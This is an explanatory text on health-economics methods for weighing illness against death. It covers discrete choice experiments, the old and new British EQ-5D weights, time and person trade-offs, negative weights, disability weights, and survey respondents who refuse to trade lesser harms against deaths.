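In a discrete choice experiment, each respondent sees several pairs of states and picks the better one in each pair. A statistical model then finds the scores that best predict everyone's choices. It puts two states far apart if nearly everyone prefers the same one, and close together if opinion is evenly split. These scores alone don't show how the states compare with being dead. To establish that, researchers can give each state a duration, include being dead as an option, or take a value for the worst state from a time trade-off.

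Adding durations brings back the problem of maximal endurable time, the point after which more time in a bad state makes a life worse. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* describes interviews with Australian adults, almost half of whom showed this pattern. They preferred a very poor state to immediate death but wanted less time in it, with tipping points between three months and two years. The pattern was far more common than the earlier Dutch comparisons with being dead suggested.

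### The EQ-5D and the new British weights

Researchers can't run a time trade-off for every patient in every trial, so they convert patients' EQ-5D answers into weights with a formula called a value set. The older version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels of severity for each of its five dimensions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. The newer EQ-5D-5L has five levels, giving 3,125.

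Nobody could value all 3,125 states, so researchers ask people to value a sample and then estimate values for the rest. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, mostly by video call, for the current British value set (*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). Each person valued ten of the study's 102 states by time trade-off. The researchers dropped any answers that people said they would reconsider, then fitted a statistical model to the remaining answers.

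The simplest model of this kind starts at 1 and makes a deduction for each problem:

$$q = 1 - (d_{\text{mobility}} + d_{\text{self-care}} + d_{\text{activities}} + d_{\text{pain}} + d_{\text{anxiety}})$$

Each dimension needs four deductions, one for every level worse than "no problems", so 20 numbers generate all 3,125 weights. An earlier value set for England, in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, used a 20-parameter model. In a model that only adds deductions, severe pain lowers the weight by the same amount whether or not the person can walk. The 3L value set, which came from interviews in 1993, took off an extra 0.269 if any dimension was at its worst level, so the effect of one problem could depend on the others. This extra deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states.

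Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, compared the old and new British weights.

| | EQ-5D-3L | EQ-5D-5L |
|---|---|---|
| Year of interviews | 1993 | 2023 |
| Weight of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average weight across all states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
| Median weight | 0.109 | 0.336 |

The weight for the worst state has hardly changed, but most illnesses now have higher weights and so count as smaller losses. The averages are across possible states, not across patients, few of whom are in the worst ones. The ranking of states has also changed, so some moves from one state to another count as an improvement under one value set and a deterioration under the other. According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, anxiety or depression and usual activities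 now matter relatively more, mobility and self-care matter relatively less, and pain is still the biggest concern.

Biz and colleagues recalculated the QALY gains in 39 decisions that NICE had made with the old weights. For 11 treatments that improved quality of life without lengthening it, the gain fell by an average of 37.5%. For 17 cancer treatments, most of which mainly extended life, it rose by 12.5%, because a year of survival in poor health counts for more under the new weights.

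The same shift reduces equivalent deaths. If a harm to quality of life came to 10,000 QALYs under the old weights, the same 37.5% reduction would bring it to 6,250 QALYs. At 50 QALYs lost per death, the harm would fall from 200 equivalent deaths to 125. The actual number would be slightly lower, because the general population's weights also rose, which increases the QALYs lost per death.

NICE's case for the change was that views from the early 1990s probably no longer match society's and that survey methods have improved. It confirmed the switch on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. The questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model all changed along with the people surveyed, so the 37.5% drop doesn't show that the British public has come to mind illness less.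 OHE warns that these simultaneous changes make the shifts in the dimensions hard to interpret.

### What moves the answers

Survey respondents often misunderstand the question. Sampson and colleagues cite a 2014 study by van Nooten and others in which more than 40% of respondents did not realise that a ten-year time trade-off implied a shorter life than they could expect. A healthy 30-year-old who imagines dying at 40 has already lost several decades before trading anything. If she overlooks this, researchers can learn little from her answer about how she would weigh an illness against an early death.

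Some respondents change the illness they are asked to imagine. *One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* reported that 26% of English respondents and 40% of Dutch respondents said they imagined some treatment or relief would be available when they thought about living in very poor health. Well over half in both countries also had trouble finding the exact point at which the two lives they were comparing were equally good.

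The order of events also affects the weights. Some time trade-offs add ten healthy years, either before the illness (lead time) or after it (lag time). In *Time to tweak the TTO*, a Dutch online survey, lead-time weights averaged 0.25 higher than lag-time weights when the whole period was 20 years, presumably because respondents were less troubled by an illness ten years away. A condition with a weight of 0.75 under lead time and 0.5 under lag time would count as twice as many equivalent deaths under lag time.

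Mentioning death in a survey also affects how people value illnesses, though researchers disagree about the direction. Sampson and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment by Sutherland and others in which values rose when the researchers replaced "dead" with other bottom anchors. They also cite Nord, who concluded in 1991 that the more prominent death is in a survey, the higher the values people give to every illness. Nord's claim is intuitive, since most illnesses look mild next to being dead, but the 1983 result points the other way.

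Beliefs about death also affect the weights. *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes* reports that people who agree more strongly with euthanasia give up more years and so produce lower weights. Those who expect to live longer are less willing to give up years. Some studies link religion to higher weights and others to lower ones. If a country became more accepting of euthanasia, its weights could therefore fall, and the equivalent deaths from its illnesses rise, even if the illnesses themselves stayed the same.

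Values also depend on whose life is at stake. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, asked 349 British adults to value health problems both for themselves and for a ten-year-old child. The average time trade-off value for the worst state was below zero for themselves but about zero for the child. An earlier study had found a similar difference, possibly because adults are reluctant to shorten a child's life. Taken at face value, the result means that the same problems are a smaller loss for a child than for an adult, which probably isn't what the respondents meant.

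The largest differences come from asking patients instead of the public. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider 2021) describes a Swedish study in which about 45,000 people valued their own current health by time trade-off. The worst state in the resulting value set had a weight of 0.34, so no state was worse than dead. In the old British value set, which came from members of the public imagining each state, 84 of the 243 states were worse than dead. A year in the worst state is a loss of 0.66 healthy years by the Swedish weights and 1.59 by the British ones, so the same harm equals about 2.4 times as many deaths under the British weights.

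Patients know what their condition is like, while the public tends to focus on the immediate loss and forget what would stay the same in their lives. But patients' answers also reflect things other than their health. In *Reporting and valuing one's own health*, some patients with chronic conditions refused to give up any years because they wanted to see their children grow up or because others depended on them. One, who had diabetes and poor sight, thought it would be selfish to choose a shorter healthy life when there were grandchildren to think of. Refusing to give up any years gives their condition a weight of 1, the same as full health. People in the worst states may also be too ill to take part in a survey, which would leave those who are coping better to set the weight.

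Democratic accountability is a stronger reason to use the public's values when deciding how to spend public money than when measuring how bad an illness is for the people who have it. A claim that a harm "equals 200 deaths" usually sounds like a claim about how bad the harm is for the people affected.

### Weights below zero

Some respondents would rather die immediately than spend ten years in a severe state. The old British survey gave them a different choice, between immediate death and ten years that began in the bad state and ended in full health. The shortest time in the bad state that anyone could choose was three months, with 117 months of full health to follow. Someone who thought this no better than immediate death, which is worth 0, gave the state a weight of

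$$3q + 117 = 0, \quad q = -39$$

One month in that state cancels out 39 months of full health. The limit of −39 comes from the survey's three-month steps. With one-month steps, it would have been −119.

Such answers can outweigh all the others in an average. Suppose 39 people give a state a weight of 0.5 and one person gives it −39. The average is −0.49, so the state counts as worse than dead although 39 of the 40 people disagree. The researchers therefore rescaled the negative answers so that the lowest possible weight was −1. In this example, changing −39 to −1 raises the average to 0.46. A year in the state then counts as a loss of 0.54 healthy years instead of 1.49, and the number of equivalent deaths falls by almost two-thirds.

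The rescaling stops one person's answer from outweighing those of 39 others, but that answer gives no reason to set the weight at −1 rather than −2 or −5. Newer surveys have the same lower limit of −1. In a lead-time trade-off, a respondent who thinks five healthy years are as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years of illness gives the illness a weight of (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5, and someone who would give up all ten healthy years gives it −1. The earlier value set for England treated an answer of −1 as meaning "−1 or lower" and used a model to estimate how much lower. Sampson and colleagues call both solutions arbitrary and point out that they contradict each other.

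Schneider would abandon the category of states worse than dead. In his example, a patient's state has a weight of −0.1, and a new treatment would let her live twenty years instead of ten at no extra cost. The extra decade counts as −1 QALY, so the treatment would fail an economic evaluation even if she desperately wanted it. Dividing a harm by the QALYs lost in deaths like hers would give a negative number of equivalent deaths.

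Sampson and colleagues argue that the line between better and worse than dead makes no difference to a health service that wants to improve health, unless it is prepared to let people in the worst states die. Schneider shows that it can make a difference without anyone noticing. Two patients have weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and a treatment costing £38,000 per patient would give each of them ten more years. They gain 3 QALYs each on average, at £12,667 per QALY, which is below a limit of £20,000. If the woman at −0.1 joins the group, the average gain falls to 1.67 QALYs and the cost rises to about £22,800 per QALY, so nobody gets the treatment. If her weight were 0, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and all three would get it.

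Schneider grants that some people would rather be dead than live in a certain state, and they can refuse treatment. He objects to using the public's answers to make that judgment for others. Respondents who say they would rather die than be confined to bed are talking about themselves, and might be horrified to learn that their answers counted against treating bedridden people who want to live. If some respondents did want others to die sooner, he thinks a decent society should ignore that preference, as it ignores racist ones.

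One reply is that patients have adapted by lowering their expectations, so their contentment is a poor guide. Schneider answers that this may be a reason to doubt patients' ratings of a cure's benefit, but that it would be absurd to tell people who value their lives that they would be better off dead. This seems right and fits the earlier finding that many elderly Swedes with negative weights were happy.

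Negative weights help the worst-off when the question is whether to relieve their suffering, and this point is harder to answer. On the old British scale, moving someone from the worst state to full health for a year is worth 1.59 QALYs, compared with 1 for an extra year of healthy life. Schneider accepts this and says his argument may not apply to treatments that mainly affect quality of life, but he doesn't think an advantage for some people justifies a disadvantage for others. With a floor of zero, though, a year of the worst agony could never count for more than a lost year of life. If a disaster left 1,000 people in the worst state for five years, the loss under the new British weights would be 7,835 QALYs, or 157 deaths at 50 QALYs each. A floor of zero would cut that to 100 deaths and disregard the answers of everyone who sincerely said the state was worse than being dead, as most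 people in Jakubczyk's Polish survey did.

Applying the floor only when valuing extra years of life, while keeping negative weights for everything else, double-counts in the same way as ignoring disability only when saving lives. Keeping someone in the worst state alive for ten years, and curing them for those years, would count as 15.7 QALYs, though the person gains only ten years of full health. Schneider also mentions using patients' own weights, which would probably all be positive, or asking the public directly whom the health service should help. His case against counting a wanted year of life as a loss is strong, but it doesn't show that no suffering is worse than being dead.

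### Disability weights and who is healthier

The surveys behind modern disability weights use paired comparisons. Respondents read short descriptions of two people, with the names of the diseases left out, and say which person is healthier. They are not asked to give up years of life or accept risks. As in a discrete choice experiment, a model converts the pattern of agreement into scores. The first round, for the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study, collected answers from 30,230 people in 167 countries.

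Everyone described in the pairs is alive, so the scores need a link to death. Population health equivalence questions, which resemble the person trade-off, provide that link. Respondents say which of two health programmes did more for the population's health. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevented a larger number, between 1,500 and 10,000, from getting a lifelong condition that isn't fatal. If respondents are evenly split when the larger number is 5,000, and everyone would otherwise have had the same number of healthy years left, the condition has a disability weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

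*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise online in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, with 255 health states. The paired comparisons gave fairly consistent results. People who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time, and the scores from the four countries were closely correlated.

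The questions about programmes did not work. For a condition with a weight of 0.2, preventing 1,500 cases does less than a third as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, while preventing 10,000 cases does twice as much. Support for the programme that prevents cases should therefore rise steeply as the number of cases grows. On average it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Support also varied little between mild and severe conditions. The researchers suspect that many people answered at random. The questions had worked better in the 2010 online survey, but 93% of its respondents had a higher education, compared with 25% in the European sample, and they had volunteered out of interest.

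Haagsma and colleagues therefore abandoned the questions about programmes. They plotted their paired-comparison scores against the 2010 disability weights for the 172 states in both studies, fitted a curve and read the new weights off it. The European weights reflect what Europeans think about who is healthier, but the exchange rate between illness and death comes from the 2010 study. The researchers say their study adds no new information on that rate.

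*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) used the same shortcut with 3,994 Dutch adults and took its scale from the 2013 edition of the global weights. Conditions ranked much as they had in the European study, with a correlation of 0.94. But for 76 of the 140 states in both studies, the Dutch weight fell outside the European study's 95% uncertainty interval. Dutch opinion may differ from that of other Europeans, or may have changed in the ten years between the surveys, which included the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the gap could also come from the studies' use of different editions of the global weights. The new Dutch weights run from 0.007 to 0.741. An older Dutch set from 1997, which medical experts produced with person trade-offs, ran from 0 to 0.93 and was higher on average. Haagsma and Charalampous advise against using the two Dutch sets in the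 same study.

Some of the results are hard to believe. In the Dutch study, severe dementia has a slightly lower weight than moderate dementia. In the European study, profound intellectual disability has a weight of 0.213 and chronic back pain with leg pain has 0.395. Respondents may not think of someone with an intellectual disability as ill, and so call that person healthier than someone in constant pain. Critics suspect a similar cause for the weight given to blindness.

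These disagreements change the number of equivalent deaths proportionally. Suppose contaminated blood products give 10,000 people HIV, and each lives for five years with symptoms before developing AIDS. The 2010 global weight for that stage is 0.186, so the loss is 10,000 × 5 × 0.186 = 9,300 DALYs. If one death counts as 50 DALYs, those years of illness equal 186 deaths. The European weight for the same description is 0.351, which gives 17,550 DALYs, or 351 deaths. The table applies the same calculation to two other conditions, each affecting 10,000 people for five years.

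| Condition | Source of the weight | Disability weight | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV with symptoms, before AIDS | Global, 2010 | 0.186 | 186 |
| HIV with symptoms, before AIDS | European, 2015 | 0.351 | 351 |
| Severe motor impairment | European, 2015 | 0.421 | 421 |
| Severe motor impairment | Dutch, 2024 | 0.263 | 263 |
| Profound intellectual disability | European, 2015 | 0.213 | 213 |
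| Profound intellectual disability | Dutch, 2024 | 0.076 | 76 |

Sampling error is too small to explain the gap for HIV. The European study's 95% interval runs from 0.299 to 0.394, or 299 to 394 deaths, and the global figure is far below it. For intellectual disability, the Dutch researchers had rewritten the description, and they suspect respondents didn't fully understand what it meant for daily life. None of these ranges includes uncertainty about how illness compares with death, because all six weights take that comparison from the global surveys. If the volunteers who compared 1,000 deaths with 5,000 cases of lifelong illness misjudged, every figure in the last column is wrong in the same direction.

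## Experiments that ask how many lesser harms equal a death

In time trade-offs and standard gambles, people answer questions about their own lives, and analysts then use the answers to compare harms to different people. In a person trade-off, respondents instead choose which of two groups of patients to help, and researchers vary the size of one group until the respondent considers helping either group equally important. No other common survey method comes closer to a direct question about how many cases of an illness are as bad as a death.

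### From a tie to a quality weight

Patrick, Bush and Chen devised the method in 1973 and called it "equivalence of numbers". Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, illustrate their scheme with a choice between two policies. One saves the lives of 500 people, who will be blind afterwards. The other saves 100 people and returns them to full health. Suppose a decision-maker considers the policies equally good. The usual formula turns this tie into a quality weight:

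$$\frac{n}{m} = \frac{V(x) - V(w)}{V(z) - V(y)}$$

Here $m$ is the 500 people whose health would go from $w$ to $x$, $n$ is the 100 people whose health would go from $y$ to $z$, and $V$ is the quality weight of each state. Everyone would die without help, so $V(w)$ and $V(y)$ are both 0. $V(z)$ is 1 because $z$ is full health. That leaves $V(x)$ = 100/500 = 0.2 as the weight for blindness.

An analyst can then use subtraction to value a harm that the decision-maker never considered. If blindness has a weight of 0.2, each year of blindness counts as a loss of 0.8 healthy years, so 1,000 people going blind is equivalent to 800 deaths among people with the same number of years ahead of them. This might surprise the decision-maker, who was asked only to compare saving people who would be blind with saving people who would be healthy.

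Doctor and colleagues also describe a more cautious formula, which fits objections that Peter Ubel and others raised in 2000. It gives a value to each change in health instead of each state. The 0.2 is then only the value of going from death to blindness, as a fraction of the value of going from death to full health, and researchers can't infer from it the value of going from sight to blindness. This formula is less practical, because researchers would have to ask about every change separately instead of subtracting one weight in a table from another.

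### The first disability weights

Turner and colleagues describe how a panel of public health experts assigned the original DALY weights of 1993 to six classes of disability, defined by how far people could carry on everyday activities. The 1996 revision was the first to use person trade-offs. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, ten health experts valued 483 states of health. The resulting weights listed by Üstün, Rehm and colleagues include 0.223 for angina, 0.619 for major depression and 0.895 for quadriplegia. A year of quadriplegia for 1,000 people therefore counted as much as a lost year of life for 895 people.

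A panel of ten people is small, and the choice of panel can affect the results. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* describes a study in which health professionals rated seven of nine states as less severe than the general public did. It also describes a study covering five Western European countries, in which agreement was lower for weights from person trade-offs.

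The bigger dispute was over the questions the 1996 panel answered, which were two kinds of person trade-off. *QALYs, person trade-offs, and the Pareto principle* (Østerdal, 2004) sets out the arithmetic. The first question is how many people with a disability would have to gain a year of life for this to be as good as 1,000 healthy people gaining a year. If the answer is $k$, the quality weight is $1000/k$. The second question is how many people would have to be free of the disability for a year for this to be as good as keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for that year. If the answer to this one is $k$, the weight is $1 - 1000/k$. An expert who answers 5,000 to the second question gives the disability a weight of 0.8, and has to answer 1,250 to the first to be consistent.

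An expert who thinks a blind person's life is as important to save as anyone else's would answer 1,000 to the first question, which gives blindness a weight of 1. To be consistent, she must answer the second question by saying that no number of cures for blindness could equal saving even one life. If she thinks curing blindness is worth something, she has to change her first answer and say that 1,000 healthy people should come before 1,000 blind people.

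The exercise did require the two answers to match. In *The value of DALY life*, Arnesen and Nord (1999) argued that this forced people to violate their ethical beliefs and to devalue the lives of disabled people. They also surveyed other visiting researchers after a workshop in Rotterdam where everyone had tried the method. Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and the other organisers complained that the survey had left them out. Arnesen and Nord replied that it made no sense to ask the people running the exercise what it felt like to be put through it.

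The two sides were fairly close on the main point, since Essink-Bot and her co-authors agreed that the two questions are different and so need not produce the same weight. But they denied that DALYs treat disabled people's years as worth less. They defended the weights as necessary for counting the benefit of a cure, much as Chappell does for QALYs. That is a good reason to have weights, but it doesn't justify making people change their answers about whose life to save.

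### Three conditions for the usual formula

Doctor and colleagues proved that, under three background assumptions, the usual formula holds if and only if a decision-maker's preferences satisfy marginality, anonymity and additivity. They assume that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, that adding people whose health stays the same makes no difference, and that for any two improvements in health, there are numbers of people at which the two are equally good. The last assumption alone excludes anyone who thinks no number of minor cures could equal a life.

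Marginality means that two policies are equally good if they give every patient the same chance of the same improvement, regardless of how one patient's outcome is connected to another's. Someone violates marginality if they would pay extra to make sure that at least one village gets clean water, instead of tossing a coin for both or neither.

Anonymity means it doesn't matter who gets the improvement, so curing a veteran is as good as curing a civilian with the same illness. Many people might disagree when one patient is a child. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, designed an Australian survey to find out how much more weight, if any, the public gives to a child's health gain than to an identical gain for an adult.

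Additivity means that improvements in health can be split into steps, and the steps divided among different people, without changing their total value. For example, moving one person from poor to fair health and another from fair to good is as good as moving a single person from poor to good. Additivity is the condition that permits subtraction. The cautious formula needs only marginality and anonymity.

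To test marginality and additivity, the researchers gave 113 students in Los Angeles and Rotterdam a set of choices, each involving two equal-sized groups of patients.

| Condition | Starting health | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginality | Both groups poor | An even chance that both groups reach good health or neither improves | One group reaches good health, and chance decides which |
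| Marginality | One group fair, one poor | An even chance that both groups move up a level or neither does | One group moves up a level, and chance decides which |
| Additivity | One group fair, one poor | Both groups move up a level | The poor group moves up two levels, to good |

Anyone who satisfies the conditions should be indifferent in all three rows. About 40% of the students were indifferent in each test of marginality, and about 25% were indifferent in both. Most of the others preferred Policy B, apparently because it guaranteed that somebody would benefit. However, its lead over Policy A was small enough to be due to chance.

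In the test of additivity, a clear majority of the students chose Policy A. Both policies leave one group in fair health and the other in good health, so the final results can't explain this preference. The students seem to have cared that everyone gets something under Policy A.

The marginality result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts even the slightest preference as a violation and some answers were unstable. For the 30 students whose other answers fitted expected utility theory exactly, one check in effect repeated the first question, and 20% of them switched between indifference and a preference. When the researchers adjusted the odds to allow for how each student weighed probabilities, support for marginality fell further and most students switched to Policy A. Doctor and colleagues treat that result with caution. The failure of additivity is much harder to attribute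 to noise, because the answers leaned so strongly one way.

Several health economists had promoted person trade-offs because they expected them to capture the public's concern for fairness. The theorem shows that the formula can accommodate little of that concern. A respondent may reasonably want to guarantee that someone benefits, or that everyone gets a share, but the weight calculated from her answer will then reflect both that preference and her view of the illness.

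### The same people, asked in two ways

Interviews show how additivity fails in practice. In *Trading people versus trading time*, by Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), interviewers recruited members of the public in and around a small American city, many at an airport or a laundromat, and asked them to think aloud. The analysis covered 64 people, who each answered a time trade-off question about two imaginary friends and later a person trade-off question.

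One group of 22 people said how many people who already had paraplegia would have to be saved from an infection, fatal without treatment, for this to be as good as saving 100 healthy people. Their time trade-offs predicted a median answer of 130, but 91% said 100 when asked directly. One woman would rather have lived less than a day in perfect health than 50 years with paraplegia, but she valued the two groups' lives equally. A man said "More power to 'em" of people who lived with paraplegia, though he wouldn't have wanted to live with it himself.

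These answers make sense, because people imagined their own lives in the time trade-off and thought about whom they had a right to pass over in the person trade-off. Two-thirds of the group mentioned equality, prejudice or concern for the worse-off during the person trade-off, compared with one person during the time trade-off.

A second group of 22 compared saving 100 healthy people from the infection with treating people who had just injured their spines and would otherwise develop paraplegia. The median answer was that 135 such treatments were as good as saving the 100 lives. Putting the two medians together gives an odd result:

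| Change in health | Value |
|---|---|
| From death to life with paraplegia | 100/100 = 1 |
| From paraplegia to full health | 100/135 = 0.74 |
| Both steps added together | 1.74 |
| From death to full health, in one step | 1 |

Additivity requires the last two rows to be equal. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contained different people, and the first considered long-standing paraplegia while the second considered a new injury. But each answer makes sense on its own. People can think that a wheelchair user's life is fully worth saving and also that preventing paralysis is very important.

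The second group's answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 100 treatments to 3,250. At the median answer, 1,000 cases of paraplegia would equal about 740 deaths. They would equal 1,000 deaths at the lower end of this range and 31 at the upper end. The QALY formula can convert any of these answers into a weight, but with only 22 people, the median could easily have been different.

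Most other person trade-offs favour saving lives more strongly than ordinary quality weights do. Damschroder and colleagues note that in nearly all earlier comparisons, respondents required more cures to equal one life saved than their own valuations of the illness predicted. *Social evaluation of health care versus personal evaluation of health status* compared several questionnaires with person trade-off answers from people in Norway and Australia, and concluded that the EuroQol instrument, the forerunner of the EQ-5D, gave health states values that were too low. If the person trade-offs are right, calculations based on such weights overstate the number of equivalent deaths.

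### When everyone would choose differently

One response is to put person trade-off weights into the QALY formula, so that the total reflects society's views as well as what patients want for themselves. Østerdal proves that this generally conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that if some people prefer one outcome and nobody prefers the other, the first is better.

Weights from person trade-offs can lead a health service to choose an option that none of its patients wants. Suppose everyone considers a year with a certain illness as good as half a year in full health, but in a person trade-off they say that giving 1,500 people a year with the illness is as good as giving 1,000 people a healthy year. The trade-off implies a weight of 2/3. If the service can give each patient either ten years with the illness or six healthy years, every patient would choose the six healthy years,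 because ten years with the illness are worth only five to them. With a weight of 2/3, the service counts the ten years as 6.7 QALYs, more than the six from the healthy years, and chooses the ten years with the illness.

Østerdal recommends keeping the two kinds of information apart. Time trade-offs would provide the quality weight, here 0.5, and the person trade-off would show how much society cares about the way benefits are spread. One simple way is to raise each person's QALYs to a power $\alpha$ before adding them up. The answers in the example then give

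$$1{,}000 = 1{,}500 \times 0.5^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha \approx 0.58$$

An exponent below 1 means that a person's second QALY counts for less than their first. This avoids the conflict with the Pareto principle, but the effect on equivalent deaths depends on what the exponent applies to. In the earlier example of the very mild lifelong ailment, plain addition makes 1,000 cases at 0.06 QALYs each equal to one death at age 20. If the exponent applies to the QALYs each person stands to lose, only 57 cases equal one death, because many small losses count for more than one large loss of the same total size. If the same exponent applies to whole lifetimes, the figure is about 1,270, because the person who dies at 20 has had much less life. An analyst who says only that the calculation "allows for fairness" could mean either method.

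### Chains that don't connect

A scale should also give the same answer whether two conditions are compared directly or through a third. If treating one person with illness A is as good as treating ten with B, and treating one with B is as good as treating ten with C, then treating one with A should be as good as treating 100 with C. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues tested this with 44 master's students in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (2004). The students ranked four chronic states of health, valued each by time trade-off, and then answered person trade-offs for all ten pairs of the four states and a fatal one.

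The researchers analysed 39 students who were willing to trade and whose valuations were consistent with their rankings. None met even a minimal version of the requirement. The answers were no more consistent when the states were close in severity, or when the comparison didn't involve preventing death. The researchers also raised the size of the reference group from 10 to 100 for 22 of the students, in case small numbers were the problem, but this didn't help.

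Limited aggregation is a poor explanation of these results, because the students were willing to trade and did no better with neighbouring states, where the view allows ordinary addition. They may have had no precise ratio in mind and produced a rough number each time. Limited aggregation could still explain some failures of this kind, because Voorhoeve's rule doesn't let people multiply rates along a chain.

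In practice, the number of equivalent deaths depends on which comparisons researchers happen to choose. Suppose a respondent says that one death is as bad as 4 cases of severe breathlessness, and that one case of severe breathlessness is as bad as 10 cases of leg pain, but when asked directly says that one death is as bad as 200 cases of leg pain. A researcher could then count 10,000 cases of leg pain as 250 deaths using the first two answers, or as 50 using the third. The experiment was small and its students are not typical of the public, but they were probably better than average at arithmetic, so a wider sample would not obviously give more consistent answers.

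### People who won't name a number

Many respondents say they have no rate of exchange between lesser harms and deaths, though the experiments so far mostly assume that people have one. In 1996, Ubel and three colleagues asked 42 university students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser problem to produce the same benefit as saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. Seventeen students (40.5%) said that no number of cures would be enough when the problem was a small cyst on a tendon, which caused a bulge and occasional minor pain. Only two (4.8%) said so when it was a benign growth around the brain that caused regular, debilitating headaches.

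Luptakova and Voorhoeve think the study's question is poorly suited to this purpose. Someone may believe that curing enough cysts would produce more total benefit than saving ten lives and still think it wrong to let the ten die. That person would give a number in Ubel's survey but be unwilling to act on it. Asking which group to help would reveal this unwillingness.

Damschroder and others asked a question of that kind in a 2007 internet survey of several hundred Americans. Respondents chose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million people of something less serious. With a million people on the other side, 40% still chose the ten if the lesser condition was one paralysed foot, and 7% did if it was paraplegia. The researchers then asked those who had stuck with the ten whether any number of people would change their minds, and 59% said no. Some of the others would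 evidently have switched, but only for more than a million people.

In their own study, Luptakova and Voorhoeve used a wider range of harms and recruited British adults online. The mildest condition was a fungal nail infection with discoloured toenails and slight itching. The middle one was paraplegia, and the worst was a rare disorder that gradually stops the muscles working and kills people within about thirty months. Participants first rated how hard each condition was to live with. The researchers dropped 53 people who didn't rank the three in this order, which left 389.

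Participants then advised a health service director on two choices. In each, the director could fund either a cure for 100 people with the fatal disorder or, at the same cost, a cure for people with one of the other conditions. Participants who chose to cure the fatal disorder when both groups had 100 people said how large the other group would have to be to make the choice a tie. They could also answer that such a number existed but they didn't know it, or that no number was large enough.

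| Study | Greater harm | Lesser harm | Share who always chose the greater harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and others, 1996 | Death of 10 people | Cyst | 40.5% |
| Ubel and others, 1996 | Death of 10 people | Severe headaches | 4.8% |
| Damschroder and others, 2007 | Quadriplegia in 10 people | One paralysed foot, up to a million people | 40% |
| Damschroder and others, 2007 | Quadriplegia in 10 people | Paraplegia, up to a million people | 7% |
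| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | Death of 100 people | Nail infection | 71% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | Death of 100 people | Paraplegia | 13% |

The studies used different questions and different illnesses, so the 71% doesn't show that refusals have become more common. But in all three, the same kind of respondent becomes far more willing to trade as the lesser harm gets worse.

Only 10% to 12% of the British participants answered both questions as full aggregation requires. Another 12% gave priority to the fatal disorder in both, however many people with the other condition they could help. Between 25% and 33% gave answers consistent with limited aggregation, accepting that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh 100 deaths but that no number of nail infections could. The range depends on how the researchers classified people who gave equal priority to conditions they had rated as almost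 equally bad.

That leaves at least 44% who fitted none of these views, mostly because of equivalence refusals. When both groups had 100 people, 39% gave paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority, although all of them had rated the fatal disorder as harder to live with. The share falls to 29% after leaving out those who had rated the two within ten points of each other on the 100-point scale. For the nail infection, the share was 6%.

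The two kinds of refusal distort a calculation of equivalent deaths in opposite directions. Taken literally, an equivalence refusal makes one case of paraplegia as bad as a death, which is worse than the respondent's own rating implies. An off-scale refusal counts any number of nail infections as zero deaths. Averaging all the answers could produce a moderate figure that matches hardly anyone's view.

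### Conviction, protest or confusion

The off-scale refusals look largely like a moral view rather than confusion, because they closely follow the severity of the illness. Respondents refused five times as often for toenails as for paraplegia, which they would have little reason to do if they had misunderstood the question or clicked on the first answer that would end it. Some of the people Damschroder and colleagues interviewed in 2005 also understood the numbers they were dismissing. Asked to weigh 100 people with severe breathlessness against everyone in the world having moderate leg pain, one woman answered, "I would still cure one hundred and let the six billion deal with it."

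She may have grasped the number without being able to feel its size. People's sense of how bad something is might level off as the number of victims grows, so that six billion sore legs seem hardly worse than six million. If it levels off below the badness of 100 people struggling to breathe, no number of sore legs will seem as bad. Refusals would then be a kind of error, because the last person with leg pain suffers as much as the first.

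Checking whether a person's choices go in a circle could help tell the two explanations apart. Someone whose sense of badness levels off still ranks all the groups on one scale, so her choices shouldn't go in a circle. Someone who holds Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation may give priority to a thousand moderate illnesses over one death, to a million mild illnesses over the thousand moderate ones, and to the one death over the million mild illnesses. Luptakova and Voorhoeve gave each person only two choices, both involving the fatal disorder, so their results can't separate the explanations.

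The researchers tested whether people were just defending what they thought was existing policy. Participants who read that the health service already paid for treating the fatal disorder gave somewhat more off-scale refusals than a control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, health and religion.

Equivalence refusals are more mixed. In the American experiments of 2007, their frequency depended heavily on how the researchers put the question:

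| What respondents had to do | Equivalence refusals |
|---|---|
| Choose, after a reminder that the other group would go untreated | 12% |
| Choose, as the person responsible for the decision | 21% |
| Evaluate the choice from a more detached position | 32% |
| Say which group received the greater benefit | 43% |

A firm belief that all patients deserve equal priority shouldn't vary this much. People with weaker number skills and people outraged by the idea of rationing gave more of these answers, which suggests both confusion and protest. But the people least likely to refuse were those who found the questions difficult, perhaps because they were trying to answer them.

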